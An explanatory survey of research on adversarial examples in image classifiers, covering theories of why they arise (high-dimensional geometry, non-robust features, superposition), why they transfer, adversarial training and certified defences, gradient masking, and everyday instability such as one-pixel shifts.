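Several theorems conclude that adversarial examples are unavoidable when n is large. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces: if a region holds half of the volume, nearly everything outside it is close to it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, examine one such result, by Shafahi and colleagues. Suppose a classifier assigns a class less than half of the space of possible images. Then an image from that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example with a mean squared change of at most γ per coordinate, with probability at least

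1 − U·e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

U is the highest density that the class's images reach. If U stays bounded as n grows, the probability approaches 1. But if the class's images are concentrated in a tiny part of the space, U is so large that the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images are crowded in this way. They drew a box around each class in three image collections and found that its volume shrank like e^(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The theorem applies only if πγ is about as large as λ, but the perturbations that fool networks typically have a γ of 0.0001 or less, so πγ is at most about 0.0003. The estimates of λ are crude, because the researchers had to pad each class with altered copies of its own images to get enough samples, but they are more than a thousand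 times larger than πγ.

They then trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions and found that attacks needed less change per pixel as resolution rose, even though the theorem didn't apply. For a CLIP-based classifier of the seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool 90% of the images fell tenfold, from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 by 400. But the number of coordinates rose 39-fold, so the perturbation's total L2 length roughly doubled. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is geometry or something about the networks.

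A different kind of theorem makes few assumptions about the images and strong ones about the network. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, study convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Their theorem assumes that:

- The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of one output, and no input coordinate is larger than 1 in size.
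- The weights are random draws from a normal distribution, as they are before training.
- The number of layers is a fixed constant, and the number of channels at each layer is at least a constant times the number at the next, so the width can't grow much along the way.
- The number of positions is large. Every layer has at most that many channels, and at least a constant times its logarithm.
- The activation function, which is the nonlinear step in each neuron, is smooth. It is zero at zero, its first two derivatives are bounded, and its slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero. This excludes ReLU, the most familiar choice, but allows smooth versions of it.

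For any fixed input, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95 over the random weights. The step's L2 length stays below a constant regardless of how many coordinates the input has. If most of the N coordinates are well away from zero, the input's length grows like √N, so the relative size of the change shrinks like 1/√N. A change of a smaller order would not reliably flip the sign.

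The proof is easiest to understand for an attacker who follows the gradient continuously. With high probability, the output's absolute value is at most some constant a, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3, so travelling that distance changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to cross zero. This extends the linear argument by proving that the network stays close enough to linear over that distance.

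The theorem covers only untrained networks, whose outputs aren't yet right or wrong, and it doesn't give the size of the constant. But it suggests that networks of this type start out unstable, so any stability they have must come from training.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise images and changed each one until a trained network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas natural images of a class varied in about 10 to 20, depending on the estimation method. The researchers argue that a region with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image is close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions,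 but even the most robust had about 250 dimensions by the measure that gives 10 for natural images.

The correlation is informative, but the search method makes it less surprising. The search starts from noise, which already varies in every dimension, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If the class region is close by, the final images barely differ from the original noise and keep nearly all of its dimensions. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how close the region is. A test on CLIP adds to this doubt, because gibberish text gave regions with as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

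### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are fragile because they have learned real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Suppose this average is 0.3 for a faint texture, and an attacker can shift the texture's value by up to 0.5 in each image. The worst-case average is then −0.2. The texture is a useful but non-robust feature because it helps on ordinary images and misleads on attacked ones. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so it does not discourage a network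 from relying on the texture.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong label for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another.
3. Perturb the image slightly so that the classifier gives it that wrong label.
4. Store the perturbed image with the wrong label, so that a picture that still looks like a dog has the label "cat".
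5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled. The new classifier still got 63.3% of the real test images right with random labels and 43.7% with the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary classifier got 95.3%. The 43.7% is more striking because a network that had learned the visible shapes would have applied the fixed rule to the test images and got nearly all of them wrong. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the target class.

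A second experiment removed such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist attacks and built training images that kept only the features this network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a somewhat robust classifier, which suggests that the usual architecture and training method don't fully explain the problem. But Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and measured only 2.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, against 61.6% for a network trained directly against attacks. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features. Their result makes the argument about architecture and training much weaker at the usual budget, though it still holds at small ones.

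The original paper drew several published replies. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that with random labels, some of the new classifier's accuracy can come from robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling breaks its link with the labels, but if each perturbation shifts it by 0.1 towards the new label, a weak link reappears and a network can learn it. The fixed rule prevents this, since a shift of 0.1 can't outweigh a visible feature that points the other way. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that the definition also includes mixtures of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the definition is too loose, but noted that such mixtures would have made the fixed-rule experiment fail, because an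 attack would flip only the useless part and the new classifier would learn to attach the useful part to the wrong label.

The most important reply came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards a wrong label while keeping ten others, trained on the same task, on the correct one. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelled-dataset experiment with a rule that sends each class to the next:

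| Perturbations in the training set | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the next class's label |
|---|---|---|
| Usual attack | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Attack that avoids transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new classifier learned from what the pictures visibly showed and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning flaws in one trained network that don't reflect the data.

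Nakkiran also constructed a task in which the data has no fragile features. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve the task and withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel value, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. After a ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from overfitting. These images have as many coordinates as CIFAR-10 photographs, so the example is also evidence against explaining fragility by high dimension alone.

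Engstrom and colleagues agreed that bugs exist and said they had never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing bugs won't remove the adversarial examples that come from useful features, and Nakkiran's results don't contradict that.

To find out how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. A change as large as the usual difference between two real classes indicates a feature, and almost no change indicates a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of the successful attacks at small budgets were bugs, while at larger budgets most used features. Small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes also undid most bugs. After these changes, about 86% of the examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary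 adversarial examples kept the attacker's label. The measure identifies features by whether the attack affects other networks, so it isn't independent proof that features cause transfer.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are less strange than they look because they are entangled with robust ones. On this account, a network responds to a small pattern that looks meaningless by itself but usually occurs with something a person would recognise.

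### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a proposed explanation of what happens inside the network, which the feature account mostly leaves out. Many researchers think that networks represent a concept, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the numbers that its neurons output. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If the network represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and activating one concept then slightly activates others. This interference does little harm on normal images because few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If "wheel" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated concepts, raising each of those by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the reading for "wheel". This is the same arithmetic as in the linear argument,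 with concepts in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rarely each feature appeared, since rare features can share directions with little interference. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip where features had paired off in opposite directions. Training the networks against attacks reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability affected each other.

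For ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether changing robustness changes superposition, not the reverse. They took versions trained to withstand attacks of different sizes and fitted sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The rebuilding worked better for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In a separate test, a strong attack raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351. Both results fit the superposition theory, but the first also fits the non-robust-feature account. A network that has stopped using faint patterns has fewer features to store, so its activations should be easier to rebuild even if superposition never caused its fragility.

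Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict more exactly that the overlaps between features determine which perturbation works best. In small linear networks, the perturbations found by an attack closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. But in a linear network the predicted perturbation is the gradient, which the attack follows anyway, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Their control is more convincing. When the layer had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that flipped the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

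Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the final scores. When that layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in the final layer therefore explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions there, although earlier layers might still have too few. A network also doesn't always use all the dimensions of a wide layer. Strong weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the activations of a wide layer to about six dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

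### Why perturbations transfer

High-dimensional geometry is the weakest explanation of transfer. It can explain why every network has a boundary near every image, but not why the same perturbation would cross all of those boundaries. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so two networks with independent random weights, like those in Daniely and Mehalel's theorem, should rarely share adversarial examples. The directions that trained networks share probably come from their training data.

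Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task resemble the linear classifier for that task, and so share its weaknesses. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network and tested them on two other models. When both models were wrong, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. They concluded that linear behaviour causes a significant share of the transfer between models, but not all of it. They also attacked one member of an ensemble of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starts. The ensemble still misclassified 87.9% of the examples, which is hard to explain if the errors come from quirks of individual networks.

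Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same non-robust features from the same data. They trained five architectures on the perturbed images with fixed-rule labels, all made by attacking one ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from those images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples transferred from the ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but Nakkiran's results fit the same pattern, since new networks learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

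Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. The training data shapes how a network's features overlap, and networks with similar overlaps may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts on a toy task and varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their features differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single pattern of correlation linked all the classes, the networks settled on almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

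### An experiment that would separate them

Most of these explanations are compatible. The linear argument explains how tiny changes add up, non-robust features explain where the sensitive directions come from, and superposition explains how a network might store them. Several of these causes can also produce adversarial examples on their own. In Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, overfitting was enough. In Stevinson and colleagues' toy task, every input was genuine evidence for its class, so the fragility came from compression rather than brittle patterns in the data.

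Ilyas and colleagues disagree with Stevinson and colleagues about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues hold that brittleness depends on the pattern in the data and on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on how the network stores the pattern, so the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another.

Nakkiran's experiment separated bugs from features, but no published experiment on an ordinary image classifier separates features from superposition. One could train networks on the same photographs and penalise overlap between their internal features to different degrees. If superposition is the main cause, the networks with less overlap should be much more stable while still using the faint patterns. If the patterns are the main cause, these networks should be about as fragile as the others. The relabelled-dataset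 test would show whether they still used the patterns, which matters because a network could also become stable by not using them. The main obstacle, which Gorton and Lewis also met, is that nobody has a reliable way to control superposition in a real network.

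## Can an image classifier be made stable?

Researchers can make an image classifier much more stable, but mainly against the kind of change they prepare it for. When an attacker can make only small changes to each image, the best models still classify about 75% of CIFAR-10 images and 71% of ImageNet images correctly, while undefended models get almost none right. However, these models misclassify more ordinary photographs than undefended models do, and training them takes several times as much computation. With some methods, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter the label, though models built that way often withstand real attacks less well. Many other defences failed once someone designed an attack for them.

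### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst altered version of each image:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the trainer's.

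For a linear two-class model, the gradient-sign step is the strongest attack allowed, and it lowers the score of the right answer by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues showed that adversarial training here is equivalent to subtracting this amount from that score for every image before computing the loss. Training can reduce the amount by shrinking the weights on pixels that help little. An ordinary penalty on large weights has a similar effect, but it keeps shrinking weights even when every image is safely classified, whereas the effect of adversarial training fades.

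Deep networks have no such formula, so the training program has to run an attack at every step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of one or two thousand images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
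2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, then cut back any total change larger than 8/255.
3. Repeat the second step until the attack has made ten moves.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss.

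If a pixel value starts 3/255 above its original level and the gradient always points up, its total change grows to 5/255, then 7/255, then 8/255, where it stays. The program can't prepare the altered images in advance, because each adjustment of the weights changes which perturbations are worst. With the ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a version of the loss called TRADES, which balances performance on attacked and unaltered images.

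The attack may miss the worst perturbation. As Brau and colleagues point out, the program therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and the finished model comes with no guarantee.

The first success came from training on digits perturbed by a single gradient-sign step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean and perturbed digits, and a maxout network's error on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise had left the error near 90%. When the new network still misclassified a perturbed digit, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%. It misclassified 19.6% of the digits perturbed to fool the old network, while the old network misclassified 40.9% of those perturbed to fool the new one.

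But the 17.9% error rate came from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, and a stronger attack might have found more errors. In 2017, Madry and colleagues instead trained on perturbations from several steps of projected gradient descent. Most of the strongest defences since then have been versions of that method.

### The current records

By the time RobustBench set up its public leaderboard, there were thousands of papers on adversarial robustness and little agreement about which defences worked. The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two forms of projected gradient descent, one attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack.

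Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse* |
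| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | Amini and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* |

The first four rows are the top leaderboard entries, as listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). Amini and colleagues added an operation to networks that others had trained adversarially. The operation suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its average, and it raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.7% to 75.3%.

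Bunzel found no leaderboard model newer than 2024, though work on training methods continues. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports consistent gains from training a classifier's internal activations to resemble those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator. But progress on CIFAR-10 has long been slow, and a leading entry from October 2020 already had 65.9%.

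More data and computing help, though more in some cases than in others. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million synthetic ones, and their best model reached 73.7% robust accuracy. They predicted from the trend across their training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The exact figure is unreliable because the forecast extends the trend about a billionfold beyond their largest runs and assumes that methods don't improve.

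The ceiling may partly reflect a flaw in the test. Three members of the team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model, and concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the original class. Many of these convincingly showed another class. Such images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the right answer has changed. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three people from the same team are a small sample, but the result suggests that 100% robust accuracy at 8/255 is the wrong goal for images this small.

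Scaling up brought a much larger gain on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images, using about 15 times as much computation as the previous best model. Robust accuracy rose by 11.4 percentage points. They saved most of the computation by training first on shrunken images with weak attacks, then briefly at full resolution with stronger ones.

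### Proofs instead of attacks

All of these figures are upper bounds. Certificates give lower bounds, and there are several ways to get them.

Verification programs try to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the label a finished network gives an input, but they don't make the network more stable. Exact proofs are impractical for large networks, so faster programs compute a region that contains every output the network could produce within the budget. If the same class wins everywhere in that region, the label is safe. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the region also contains outputs that the network never produces.

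Randomized smoothing both changes the classifier and certifies it. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image, runs an ordinary classifier on the noisy copy, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues (2019) gave the standard formula for how large a change to the image can be without changing that label.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label A, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, so some of them leave the region that the classifier labels A. The shape of that region is unknown, so the proof assumes the worst. Among all regions with probability p_A, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability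 on the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. Moving the image by ‖δ‖ brings the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary. A therefore keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and by the same argument the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as the L2 length of δ is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. This is the same as dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is the difference between the two Φ⁻¹ values, 4.652, and it can change by at most 2/σ = 4 per unit of L2 distance.

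A radius of 1.16 covers any change to a single pixel value, because such a change has a length of at most 1. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 image equally, the radius covers a change of about 0.003 to each, which is less than one brightness step out of 255. The usual ImageNet budget allows the attacker four steps per value.

Training on noise did little for Goodfellow and colleagues, but smoothing helps because it averages over noise far longer than the perturbation it guards against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 image has a typical length of 194. The underlying classifier may still be fragile at each noisy copy, but a shift of 1.16 can't change enough of the votes to alter the result.

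Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91, and each copy requires a full run of the network. Raising σ increases the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the noisier pictures. If σ doubles to 1 and p_A falls to 0.8, with the remaining probability on a single other label, the radius shrinks to 0.84.

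Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the sampling. Their designers limit each layer so that it can't enlarge any change to its input, for instance by keeping the largest stretching factor of its weight matrix at 1 or below. The network then has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1, compared with the bound of about 790,000 for AlexNet. A single run gives the label and the certified radius, which is the margin divided by √2, so a margin of 1.2 certifies a radius of 0.85.

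A margin of 1.2 is hard to achieve. Training can enlarge an ordinary network's margins by enlarging its weights, but a bounded network needs large differences between the classes in the image itself. Brau and colleagues therefore stress that training must push the decision boundary away from the images, because a known Lipschitz constant alone doesn't produce useful radii. Many current models also use standard attention layers, which have no fixed Lipschitz constant, so designers have to replace or modify them.

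| Method | Makes the model more stable | Gives a proof | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | No | One run |
| Verification | No | Yes, when it succeeds | A separate proof search |
| Randomized smoothing | Yes | With a stated confidence | Many noisy runs |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Yes | Yes | One run |

Huang and colleagues note that certified defences often either run slowly or do worse than adversarial training against actual attacks. These drawbacks may be acceptable to someone who needs a guarantee, but adversarial training is still the better choice for someone who wants the fewest successful attacks.

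### Does stability have to cost accuracy?

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary networks, about half of the same design and the rest of a related one. On clean images, the adversarially trained models scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. The losses were also large when the designs were the same.

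The gap is wider when the comparison is with the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-10, that model is 99.5% accurate and the most robust one is 93.6% accurate, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that each picture has one bold feature that matches its class 95% of the time, and 784 faint pixels whose values are each shifted towards the right class by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint pixels identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.2 can reverse the shift, and the average is then right only 0.3% of the time. If the bold feature is too large for the attacker to change, a stable classifier must rely on it alone and accept 95% accuracy. The faint pixels are useful but non-robust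 features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them.

Other researchers have replied that better definitions or training methods can reconcile the two goals. The disagreement depends largely on whether real photographs resemble the made-up task. I doubt they do when the perturbations are small. People label photographs accurately and mostly aren't fooled by such perturbations, so the features people can see must be enough to classify the photographs accurately.

 

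Results at larger scale support the same conclusion. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved from a small model trained on ImageNet to a large one trained on web images, clean accuracy rose from 73.4% to 83.3% and robust accuracy from 53.0% to 68.2%. With the model and data fixed, though, using three attack steps instead of one in the final stage of training raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2 points. Anyone with a fixed budget for data and computing therefore faces a trade-off, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for photographs.

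Vision-language models such as CLIP have the same problem, because adversarial fine-tuning damages the general knowledge that makes them useful. Nie and colleagues traced most of the gain in stability to the first layers. When they replaced only CLIP's input layer with one from an adversarially fine-tuned copy, robust accuracy on one image collection rose from 0% to 55.0% at 4/255. Also replacing the first attention block raised it to 80.7%. Changing the deeper layers mostly did harm.

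One method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a blurring filter at the input and a fixed pattern in the first attention block. Across 16 datasets, it beat a standard fine-tuning method by 10.8 points on clean images and 4.4 points under attack. Input filters have a poor record against attackers who know the defense, so the result will be more convincing if the method withstands attacks by other teams.

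### Outside the budget

Adversarial training protects best against the kinds of perturbation used in training. Wang, Li and colleagues list an earlier ImageNet model, trained only against L-infinity changes of 4/255, that had 56.2% robust accuracy against those changes. Its accuracy was 47.9% against L2 changes of length 2, and 23.9% against changes limited to a total of 75 summed over all pixel values (the L1 limit). On a 224-by-224 image, the L-infinity budget permits a total change of about 2,360. The L1 attack was limited to about 3% of that, but it could concentrate the change wherever it did the most damage. Their largest model scored 70.4% on the L2 test and 46.7% on the L1 test, so scale improves protection against unfamiliar changes but does not make it complete.

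Robust models also differ from people in ways that small perturbations don't reveal. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures where it was one of the two.

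That figure is not as bad as it looks, because when two models disagree and a person must pick one of their answers, exactly one model matches that person's choice, so the models' average has to be 50%. Seventeen other robust models, which weren't used to make the pictures, provide better evidence. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

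### Defences that only hid the slope

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless. This is called gradient masking, and it does not remove the perturbations that fool the classifier.

A trivial defence can block attacks that follow the gradient without making the classifier more stable. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a raw score of 7 and "dog" a score of 2, and the defender multiplies all scores by 100. The gap grows from 5 to 500, and the probability of "dog" becomes too small for a computer to store in the usual format, so it rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then exactly zero, and an attack that follows it can't make progress. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which is highest, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before, and every old adversarial example still works. An attacker can find these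 examples by using the raw scores or by attacking the original classifier.

Real defences have hidden the gradient less obviously, for example with rounding steps that have no slope or with random changes to each input. An attacker can get past rounding by computing the gradient through a smooth substitute, and past randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2018.

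*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes classifiers built on the internal activations of diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Without adversarial training, these classifiers had 71% to 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and seemed much more robust than an ordinary classifier. Huang and colleagues examined an approach of this kind by Yagoda and colleagues that adds random noise each time it classifies an image. When they averaged the attack's gradient over the noise, robust accuracy dropped substantially. With the noise held fixed, a classifier on diffusion activations still withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it needed adversarial training to be competitive at the usual perturbation sizes.

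Three easy checks can reveal masking. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and a large enough perturbation should reduce accuracy to zero. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably flawed and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time, which helps explain why so many weak defences were published. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on a high-end chip to run AutoAttack on 1,000 images with one large ImageNet model. If a defence were random and each gradient needed 20 draws, the same test would take more than four days. RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding defences that use randomness or run an optimization when classifying an image. It also invites outsiders to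 submit stronger attacks on the models it lists.

### Why few products use robust models

Robust image classifiers seem to be uncommon in commercial products, although there are no good counts. The simplest reason is that most inputs aren't attacks. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy, while the most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under attack. Even if every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. The threshold is about 9% for the ImageNet model of Wang, Li and colleagues, compared with the best ordinary model, which has 91.0% clean accuracy.

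If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls to about 0.08% of images. There is little reason to give up accuracy for stability in a photo album, but there might be good reason to do so in a system that checks identities. Bunzel argues that companies can't make this judgement properly because papers on robust models rarely report what an ordinary model would score.

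Robust models also take much longer to train than ordinary ones. Wang, Li and colleagues cite estimates of 3 to 30 times as long. Faster methods use a single attack step for each image, but their results are modest. *SORA* (2026) reports one that reached 57.3% clean and 18.6% robust accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. It used a small network and a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the usual one for ImageNet, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the records.

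Even a company willing to pay for all this would often be protected against the wrong attacks. Someone who wants to fool a deployed classifier can use stickers, blur or visible text, and has no reason to keep the changes within 4/255.

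## Do outputs also change when nobody is attacking?

Outputs do change under ordinary conditions, though much less often than under attack. Moving a photograph by one pixel changes a good classifier's label about 2% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, the scores of leading 2025 chatbots fell by 6 to 9 percentage points with the most damaging kind of typing error or missing word. Rounding inside the computer can change a chatbot's answer even when the question is identical. These average-case results measure how often a typical change alters the output, not the worst case that an attacker looks for.

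### Moving the camera by one pixel

Since a convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, one might expect it to recognise an object wherever it appears. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six such networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made each pair of nearly identical images in one of four ways:

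- They cut a random square from the photograph, then cut another one pixel away.
- They shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same with a background blended from the photograph's own colours.
- They kept the shrunken photograph in place and changed its size by one pixel.

The shifts weren't chosen to change the label, yet it changed on almost 30% of the images for some networks and methods. The first method is the best guide to normal use because the networks had trained on random crops. It changed 5% to 14% of the labels, compared with 11% to 29% for the black background.

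Azulay and Weiss blame the way these networks skip positions to save computation. Suppose a filter responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, and the next layer reads only every second position. The next layer receives the response when the wheel is at an even position, but not after the wheel moves by one pixel. Skipping in several layers multiplies the effect. In one of the networks, only shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600, are certain to preserve the features exactly. Blurring the features before skipping helps only partly.

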